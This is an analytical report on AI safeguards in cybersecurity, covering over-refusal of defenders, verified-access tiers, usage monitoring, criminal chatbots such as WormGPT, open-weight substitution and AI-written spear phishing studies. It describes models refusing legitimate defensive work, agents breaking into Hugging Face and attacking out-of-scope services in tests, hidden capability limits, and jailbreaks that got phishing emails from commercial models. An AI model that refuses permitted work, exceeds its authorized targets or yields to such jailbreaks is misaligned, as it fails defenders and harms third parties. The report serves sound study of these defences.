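The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. A classifier that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to refuse requests whose overall meaning is close to something harmful, so removing a few words from a blocklist would not solve the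 problem.

### How far to trust the figures

All three models date from 2024. Developers have since changed their refusal training and added new classifiers, so the study is poor evidence of how often current models refuse defenders. The rate could now be higher or lower.

The labels are also crude. One program assigned each request to a task by searching for keywords, and another searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including warnings such as "potentially malicious." A helpful explanation of malware might well contain those words and be counted as a refusal, so the true refusal rate for malware analysis may be lower than 34.3%.

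To check the refusal detector, three of the authors judged 200 answers themselves. The detector had classified 50% as refusals, but they classified only 35% that way. The two sets of labels matched for 80% of the answers, which implies 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe their refusal rates as upper bounds.

The overall refusal rate may still be about right. The detector flagged only 12.2% of the full collection, so the sample of 200 answers must have included an unusually large share of flagged ones. If, as in the sample, 65% of the flagged answers were real refusals and 5% of the others were missed refusals, the true rate would be 0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8%, or about 12.3%. The errors matter more for comparisons between tasks, because the detector may make more of them on some subjects than on others.

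Some of the most striking figures come from few cases. The models refused 50% of the requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization, but judging by the percentages, there were only about ten such requests. The 43.8% for system hardening could represent as few as seven refusals out of 16. The experiment with rewritten requests is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers rewrote requests that a model had already refused. The refusal rate therefore could not rise, and the model might have answered some of the requests on a second try even without the rewording.

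The study counts every refusal as an error because every request came from the competition. But one request was for a tool to try passwords across an entire network, supposedly to train students. There was some reason for caution, since a model could not verify that purpose.

More importantly, the study contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show that safeguards hindered defenders more than attackers, only that they hindered defenders. It also doesn't report whether the teams that got more refusals did worse in the competition.

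### Complaints about newer models

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as a version of Mythos that would be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The backlash that made headlines after the launch was over hidden limits on the model's help with AI research, not the cybersecurity block. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage" over these limits, which Anthropic then withdrew.

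Users learn when a cybersecurity block makes their request fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, so they can try another model or apply for verified access. If a limit is hidden, they may blame the model's ability or trust a poor answer.

Anthropic says its classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* also reports. This is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security. If security work makes up 2% of sessions, and the classifiers interrupt all of it and 2% of everything else, the average is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 2%, or just under 4%. The figure could therefore be accurate even if security staff found the model almost unusable.

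Anthropic has since acknowledged more bluntly, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work," and it mentions continuing efforts to reduce false positives in secure programming. Under Anthropic's October rules, anyone can still use these models to review code for security, find flaws in their own software and sort through security alerts. But the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, even though Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classed taking malware apart as benign.

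*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that defenders lose time when safeguards meant for the general public interrupt their work. Its main example is Hugging Face, which had to switch to an open-weight model during the July attack. Bianco says the switch delayed the company's response, and that most organizations would have lacked the expertise to make it at short notice.

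Bianco thinks defenders who accepted the penalty used to get commercial models that were much better than the alternatives, but that open-weight models have now closed most of the gap. He advises security teams to record how often their model refuses, and to either keep a second model ready or use one that never refuses.

Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can hinder defenders, but one incident can't show how often this happens. Following the advice to record refusals would help to show that, and would take little effort. Replacing the main model with one that never refuses is riskier. Bianco himself accepts that guardrails can help keep AI agents in check, and a security team that gave them up would need some other way to control its agents.

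### Verifying the user

The model cannot check a student's claim that she is on the defending team. Developers mainly answer the objection with verified access, in which the company checks her identity and employer before she starts.

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. By April, when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

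Anthropic originally ran two programs. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to a group of organizations that protect the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program served other vetted professionals. In October, Anthropic merged them into one program with three tiers, all of which include its most capable models. *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the top tier allows work even on power grids, banks and flight control systems.

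| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals with a paid plan | Defensive work, including malware analysis |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations that pass an in-depth review involving the US government | The most sensitive systems |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and adults with a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response and checking repairs, with fewer refusals from several general models |
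| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing and writing code that exploits flaws, with specialized cyber models and fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra |

Applicants to Anthropic's program must identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic then assigns them to the highest tier they qualify for. OpenAI requires individuals to prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to gain access. Neither company promises approval, and OpenAI adds that a commercial contract does not guarantee access.

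Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic's usage policy applies to them in full, and the company can narrow or withdraw their access. OpenAI prohibits work on any system that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. It also forbids approved users to resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Some requests will still trigger safeguards, even in Daybreak Red.

The difference between the tiers can be large. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The Daybreak Blue version responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Daybreak Red, responded to 95%.

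Daybreak Blue removed the separate cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model responded to hardly any more of these requests, probably because its own refusal training was blocking nearly all of them. Loosening one safeguard may therefore do little for a defender if another blocks the same work. However, the test covered advanced attack techniques, for which Daybreak Blue is not intended, so it does not show how well that tier handles malware analysis.

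### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released its strongest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws, confirms they are real and stays within the limits a researcher sets. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) explains that the model is a version of GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI also rates it Critical.

In an early trial on the Firefox browser, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as highly severe and has since fixed in many cases. OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside company that tested both models, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

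OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to respect limits partly because the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. To test this training, OpenAI gave the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that were easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it observed no violations.

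These results are reassuring about accidents, but the test did not cover users who lie about what they have permission to attack. A model that attacks only its assigned target will still attack the wrong company if the user names that company as the target.

OpenAI therefore restricts who can use GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that the model went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. Organizations in Daybreak Red need separate approval from OpenAI to use it. By default, requests through its programming interface must also come from an approved network, which makes a stolen password less useful. OpenAI plans to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers.

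The case for this head start is that it is temporary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window," a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before the same abilities become widely available. The head start helps only to the extent that defenders complete repairs in that time.

### Small organizations and delays

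In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) doubts that restricting access to the model will give a head start to everyone who needs one. Large companies can get approval and pay for the model, but their products depend on free software that small teams maintain without a security budget. These teams may face attackers with powerful tools before getting such tools themselves.

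This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber and Daybreak Red, which OpenAI generally reserves for organizations. It is weaker for the lower tiers. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, and Anthropic invites independent software maintainers to apply for Defense Access, which includes the same models as its higher tiers.

Both companies have also offered defenders direct help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits. Anthropic (2026) launched its Cyber Mission in October with free, regular security scans for open-source projects, and with models and on-site engineers for organizations that protect power grids, water systems and transportation. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects still have to find time to fix the flaws these scans reveal. Anthropic concedes that although its Glasswing partners have found many vulnerabilities, this has not yet reduced risk enough.

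Other small organizations have no security staff and pay an outside firm. Anthropic's approval covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate approval to use the looser safeguards to protect a client. The client may receive a finished report or repaired code but may not use the model or see its raw output. Anthropic has not yet begun to review applications for security products that customers would operate themselves. OpenAI likewise excludes customer work from ordinary Daybreak access and directs security companies to a partner program. The protection a small clinic gets may therefore depend on whether its contractor has gone through an extra review.

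Anthropic also considers whether an organization's location would let a government compel it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions reduce the chance that an attacker gets the model, but a hospital in a country that raises this concern has no way to resolve it.

The review also takes time. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days, and customers who use Mythos through another company's cloud may wait about five more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so over a weekend. A company that discovered such an attack on a Monday and applied that morning might not hear back until Wednesday of the next week. Verified access would help the hospital analyst only if the analyst or the hospital had applied before the malware appeared.

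Models can refuse requests even from an approved team if it has not prepared. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular staff or projects. Several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also keep their standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users. The safeguards therefore hinder a team most when it needs the newest model and has only the lower tier.

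### When an approved user is the attacker

Verification confirms who someone is but can't predict what they will do later. A dishonest employee could misuse an employer's account, and a criminal could steal one. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, either would get responses to 95% of advanced requests instead of 1.5%, so one mistaken approval can do more damage than one filter error.

Security keys and approved networks make theft harder. Anthropic is also giving users with Defense Access until December 15 to adopt a sign-in method that resists phishing and stop using API keys, which are long passwords that programs use. These measures don't stop a dishonest employee with legitimate access, so the developers also monitor what approved users do.

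Verified access therefore replaces some blocking with surveillance. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. By default, people may review what the automated systems flag.

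That is a serious demand for a security team, because its requests may describe unpatched flaws or contain evidence from a client's network. Anyone who broke into the stored records would learn the organization's weaknesses. Many regulated companies had chosen zero data retention, under which the provider analyzes requests and answers and then discards them. On June 9, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic changed its terms for these customers' use of its Mythos-class models, although some could still qualify for an exemption.

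A provider that retains no user data protects privacy, but its filters can check only one request at a time and can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions.

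### Monitoring without keeping the data

In November, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool meant to resolve this conflict. The customer stores its requests and answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's in some versions, search the records for patterns across several requests. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case," an alert that contains none of the original text, and the customer's security team investigates it.

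Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and that nobody may use them to train models or classifiers. The tool looks for deliberate misuse and for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. This arrangement should make verified access acceptable to some organizations that could not let an outside company keep their records.

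Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also requires the customer to pay for log storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must also provide staff to review alerts. A bank with analysts on duty all night can do that, but a small company may leave a weekend alert unread until Monday.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when the suspect is a dishonest employee or a runaway agent, because the customer wants to stop either one. It helps much less when the customer is the attacker and has passed verification under false pretenses, because the alerts then go to the attacker.

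OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, instead sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the requests or answers behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers with zero data retention must set it up before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI can learn that something may be wrong even if the customer would rather hide it, but it has to decide what to do without reading the conversation. After a false positive, an honest security team could lose access in the middle of an incident unless it agrees to show OpenAI what it was working on.

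## The objection that attackers can use other models

Attackers who cannot get verified access can look for a model with weaker safeguards or none. Critics conclude that blocking a request on one model mostly moves the misuse to another, while honest users still have legitimate requests blocked by mistake.

Katie Moussouris, who helped renegotiate an international agreement on exports of dual-use software, made this objection when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Techzine's *Fix this code* reports that she warned the restrictions harmed defenders more than attackers, because they did not cover open-weight models or Chinese alternatives. She joined more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders in asking the government to reverse the order. Her reasoning about the export ban also applies to content filters.

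### The argument and its premises

The objection starts from the fact that a safeguard works only on the model that has it. Anyone can run an open-weight model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing. If that model writes phishing emails or malware about as well as the model with safeguards, attackers will switch to it and the safeguards will prevent little.

The objection is right that OpenAI's filters cannot check what someone types into another company's model. Its claim about open-weight models is also well supported. People who download a model can leave out the content filter, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that they can often reverse the refusal training easily. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies or, as Bengio and colleagues add, make users install a repaired version.

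The rest of the argument is less certain. Another model may work equally well for some tasks but not for others. Attackers may also lack the skill or equipment to switch, or may give up. The market for AI services aimed at criminals offers some evidence on both points.

### Models sold to criminals

WormGPT, which appeared in mid-2023, was one of the first of these services to become widely known. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, traces it to GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released two years earlier. Subscriptions generally cost €60 to €100 a month. WormGPT closed on August 8, 2023, the day the reporter Brian Krebs published its creator's name. Its operators blamed media attention.

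In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced $28,325 in payments to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The payments continued until September 12, five weeks after the announced closure. The researchers had paid for access but never received it, and other buyers reported the same. The revenue therefore shows that criminals wanted such a tool, but not that they got to use one.

Lin and colleagues found 14 services on sale in 2023 and obtained nine of them. They identified the underlying model for seven, in some cases by comparing its answers with those of known models. Six ran on models from OpenAI and only one on an open-weight model. Most of these sellers resold access to a commercial company's model, sometimes with a jailbreak added.

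The services varied greatly in quality. When Lin and colleagues asked them for malicious code, the share of answers containing a program that compiled ranged from 5% to 67%. The researchers also asked for code to exploit two publicly known flaws and received 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Some services produced basic attacks that succeeded against a training website with deliberately simple flaws.

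The phishing messages were readable but not especially convincing. In a test with 83 participants, people recognized 78% of the AI-written phishing emails and 69% of the older, human-written ones. They also mistook more than a third of the legitimate emails for phishing, so their detection rates partly reflect general suspicion. The test left out sender addresses and links, and the models that wrote the emails are more than three years old, so it is weak evidence of what criminals can produce today.

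By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models they depended on, and two when their websites went down.

Other sellers then used "WormGPT" as a brand name. Simonovich examined two later versions, from October 2024 and February 2025. One apparently ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The other passed its users' requests to Grok, xAI's commercial model, along with instructions meant to override its safeguards.

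In late 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two newer tools. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month or $220 for permanent access, and its sellers would not disclose what it ran on. KawaiiGPT was free. Both wrote fluent phishing messages and working but rudimentary malicious scripts. Unit 42 concluded that such tools let novices launch attacks that used to require expertise. But it did not test what customers achieved with the tools, and each tool's operators reported only about 500 subscribers or registered users.

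*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of an underground fraud forum, only partly supports the idea that AI has opened cybercrime to novices. Members discussed AI mostly in the preparation stage, when they were acquiring tools and learning methods. In the later stages, when criminals carry out the fraud and collect the money, only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to AI use, though, because people may stop mentioning a tool once it becomes routine.

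Sellers have also continued to rely on commercial models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that criminals were struggling to develop their own models. It cited Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a private, custom-built AI for writing malware and phishing messages. But Xanthorox ran on several existing products, including Google's Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts it had identified. Criminals' use of AI has grown since then. In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as moving toward "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

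The history of these services partly supports the critics, because whenever a service closed, another seller found a model to use. But it also suggests that open-weight models are not a perfect substitute for commercial ones. If they were, sellers would have had little reason to build on models whose owners can retire them or close the seller's account.

### How open-weight models respond to malicious requests

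CAISI has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. These figures don't measure how often the models comply without a jailbreak.

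Two later evaluations did not cover malicious requests. CAISI measured the capability and political censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A more recent model, GLM-5.2, was harder to jailbreak. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten long tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws and stated no criminal purpose, so an attacker who didn't reveal a bad intention would have faced few refusals.

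The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, in July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network.

The US government has a stake in these comparisons, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates." But the British institute, AISI, reached a similar conclusion about safeguards in its own tests, finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but that refusals hardly hindered the work.

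All these tests left the models' refusal training in place, but anyone who runs a copy can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models. Better refusal training in GLM-5.2 will stop some careless or unskilled users, but not determined ones.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. The most recent estimate for cybersecurity is six to seven months, from *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI.

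| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Cyber capability | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

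OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. If the lag of six to seven months also held for this model, an open-weight model would match it in March or early April 2027. This is only a projection, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in cyber capability that the best closed models made in April 2026.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend heavily on the choice of test. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. On a wider set that included unpublished questions, CAISI found it closer to a model released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models* also concludes that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap if the company hosting the open-weight model runs it badly.

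Even an accurate estimate of the lag between model releases does not show how long a block delays an attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the gap between release dates, the time a particular group needs to switch models, and the time until an attack takes place. A criminal group that already runs an open-weight model could switch in an afternoon, while a lone beginner might never manage it. The paper recommends listing each group's alternatives before claiming that a restriction delays attackers, and stating what protection defenders can put in place during the delay.

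### Why a block may still help

Supporters of blocking reply that the gap is widest where the possible damage is greatest. The British and American testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models, with their filters switched off, achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. The comparison therefore shows what the filters keep from attackers.

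The gap was smaller in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best closed models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 still finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for those models.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one success in ten attempts, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders, which could not happen in the simulation. Still, the result shows that a less reliable model can be an adequate substitute when failure has few consequences for the attacker.

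Cost is unlikely to stop attackers from using other models. AISI estimated that a long run against the same simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for two older Claude models.

Another reply is that small obstacles deter unskilled users. Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model. Copies survive elsewhere, but Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual offenders. Large models also need expensive processors. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-center hardware that few people have at home, though anyone can rent it. The frauds around WormGPT were another obstacle, since some buyers paid and got nothing.

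These obstacles have weakened as tools have become easier to use. Unit 42 often needed less than five minutes to set up KawaiiGPT. Attackers also don't have to switch to an open-weight model, since FAR.AI found in its tests that some commercial models were easy to jailbreak.

The provider of a closed model can also watch for misuse and ban the people responsible, as Google did with Xanthorox. Monitoring is a reason to keep safeguards on commercial models, but a filter that drives criminals to open-weight models may leave the provider knowing less about what they are doing.

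Monitoring works only if the company acts on what it finds. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots on two legitimate hosting platforms in 2023 and reported them, but 150 were still available in March 2024. Attackers can also use stolen credentials, which Google Threat Intelligence Group says are sold on a thriving black market. Closing a stolen account also cuts off the innocent customer, and the thief may have other accounts.

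### Uplift depends on the date

The two sides disagree about uplift, which is how much a model helps an attacker compared with the other tools available at the time. Let p be the attacker's chance of success with the model unblocked, q the chance with the best alternative, and b the chance that the block holds. The block lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by b × (p − q).

Suppose that 100 attackers want to do something difficult. With the strongest model and no safeguards, 60 would succeed. With the best alternative, 10 would. If the safeguards stop 90 of the attackers, those 90 turn to the alternative and 9 of them succeed. Of the 10 who get past the safeguards, 6 succeed. The safeguards therefore reduce the number of successful attackers from 60 to 15.

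Six months later, a better open-weight model raises the chance of success with the alternative to 50%. Of the 90 blocked attackers, 45 now succeed, along with the same 6 who get past the safeguards. That makes 51 successful attacks, and the same safeguards now prevent only 9. If they block as many honest users as before, there are five times as many false positives for each attack prevented.

A developer should therefore review its blocks when other models improve. A wide safety margin may make sense when a model is released but be hard to justify a year later. Anthropic made this kind of comparison between models when it found that weaker ones could do what the June bypass had got Fable 5 to do.

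Preventing nine attacks may still be worthwhile, and preventing the earlier 45 still has value when the alternative improves. By then, defenders may have repaired the flaws that those attackers wanted to exploit. If defenders have done nothing, many of the attacks may only have been postponed.

The objection can mislead when each developer considers only its own model. If two companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, either can correctly say that blocking malicious requests on its own model would achieve nothing, but if both blocked them, attackers could use neither model. This is a good reason for commercial developers to agree on common standards, though such standards don't help once an equally capable open-weight model has been released.

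### Phishing text and advanced malware

The substitution argument is strongest for phishing text. A convincing email needs fluent language and a plausible story, and even modest models can supply both. One of the services that Lin and colleagues tested ran on an OpenAI model that was already old in 2023, and every phishing email it wrote was readable by their measure. In the formula, p and q are nearly equal for this kind of text, so even a block that never fails prevents very little phishing.

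The argument also applies to simple malware, such as the basic scripts that Unit 42 obtained from WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT. It is weaker for advanced malware that depends on exploiting well-protected software. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution for any of the 41 Chrome flaws, which suggests that, in July, blocking this work on the best closed models denied attackers a capability they could not get from an open-weight model.

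That advantage has since narrowed for at least one kind of attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a later model in the same series as GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix reveals where the flaw is.

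## Do the safeguards stop phishing text?

A malware filter can at least examine the code, but a good phishing email may contain nothing harmful. An office manager's reminder to change passwords becomes phishing if a criminal sends the same words to the same staff with a link to a fake login page. The harm depends on who sends the message, who receives it and where the link leads. The developer's filter usually has none of this information, because the user adds these details after copying the text out of the chatbot.

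Developers can block requests that state a criminal purpose or ask for a message in the name of a real bank. They have much less evidence of bad intent when someone asks for a charity appeal, a job offer or a delivery notice, and a chatbot that refused all of these requests couldn't help charities, recruiters and shops write such messages. Even an open request for a phishing email can be legitimate, since many companies test their staff with simulated attacks.

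### The 2024 experiment

Spear phishing is phishing in which the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether AI could run such a campaign without human help. The researchers recruited 101 people through university campuses and mailing lists. The participants expected marketing emails and learned the real purpose afterwards. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails. The links led to a harmless survey, and the researchers recorded who clicked.

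| Emails | Tailored to | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | People at universities | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers | 54% |
| Written by AI | Each recipient | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | Each recipient | 56% |

Refusals hardly hindered the researchers. Most models refused requests that openly asked for phishing but complied when the request did not reveal the purpose. None refused to collect information about the targets.

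The AI emails clearly worked better than ordinary spam, but the tie with human experts is less informative. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the fully automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their entire group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient. An expert who spent half an hour on each target might have done better.

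In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the published version of the study, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) add that a formatting error affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received the faulty emails, 72% clicked. That implies 8 clicks out of 11, which leaves 5 out of 13, or 38%, for the correct emails. The experts' result therefore depends heavily on the formatting error.

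All the click rates may understate the danger. Only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their reward within a week, and some of the others may never have opened the email.

### Chatbots and older volunteers

Reuters reporters asked six chatbots for emails that would defraud older people (*We set out to craft a phishing scam*, September 2025). Grok wrote one on request. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek mostly refused openly fraudulent requests at first, but the reporters got all five to comply with little effort. The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok turned down one request, then complied with the same one a few minutes later in a new session.

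Fred Heiding, who had led the 2024 experiment, worked with Reuters on the test. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) measured refusals more systematically. They sent each of six models 40 requests, ten of each of four types. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four models each complied with at least 70% of requests of at least one type. With only ten requests per type, a single answer changes a rate by ten percentage points. Requests of one type stated no criminal purpose, so models had less reason to suspect fraud in them.

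GPT-5 did well in Heiding and Lermen's test, but reporters had little trouble getting phishing emails from it. Heiding and Lermen sent each request once, while the reporters could continue the conversation after a refusal. A refusal rate for single requests overstates how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

The reporters generated several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. Heiding tested these on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. Since the test included no human-written emails, it cannot show whether AI made the messages more effective.

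Reuters compares the 11% with a figure from Proofpoint, a security company, which found that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails its clients sent to their employees in 2024 succeeded. But the 11% is a share of volunteers, not emails. The volunteers received 268 emails in all, up to three each, and 12 of those succeeded, or 4.5%, which is slightly below Proofpoint's rate. This doesn't show that AI-written emails are less effective, because employees and retired people may behave differently and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

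Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta AI, three from Grok and one from Claude. The test was too small to rank the chatbots, but it shows that even a model that refused relatively often could write an email that worked.

### Larger studies in 2026

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested spear phishing on about 7,700 people. The recipients were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, according to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026). The researchers started with only an email address, searched the web for information about its owner and had AI write a tailored message. Phishing Tackle, a security training company, reports that the personalized emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each.

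This is much stronger evidence about personalization than the 2024 experiment because the sample was much larger. Refusals evidently did not stop the researchers from automating the attack on that scale. But comparing tailored emails with generic ones can only show how much the personal details help, not whether AI writes better than people.

*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 9,000 people at a large university, in which the phishing emails came from inside the organization. The AI-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

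In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) studied how much an attacker needs to know about a target. They collected public Instagram posts from 200 people and used AI models to generate more than 18,000 emails, which they did not send. As few as ten posts per person were enough. The emails typically mentioned 17 to 50 names, places and other specific details, but only one or two of these came from the target's posts, and the models invented most of the rest.

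People who read samples rated the AI emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. The researchers measured suspicion rather than clicks, and tailored emails have an obvious advantage over bulk phishing. Commercial models usually blocked explicit requests for phishing, but the researchers got past these safeguards too. They collected their data in 2024 with models such as GPT-4, so the results do not show how well current safeguards would hold.

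### Where the 95% figure comes from

GAO does not name the academic study behind its claim that generative AI could cut phishing costs by more than 95%. The most likely source is a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article by Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, which gives the same figure without showing the calculation. Two papers from the same research group include calculations with similar results.

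*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) valued an attacker's time at $100 an hour. The researchers estimated that tailoring emails to 112 people by hand would take 590 minutes, or $983.33 (misprinted in the paper as $98.33). They guessed that a fully automated system would take 15 minutes, or $25, a saving of 97.5%. But they had not yet built such a system, and they assumed that its emails would succeed 66% of the time, like the best handmade ones. In their own test, the emails GPT-4 wrote without expert guidance had succeeded only 30% of the time.

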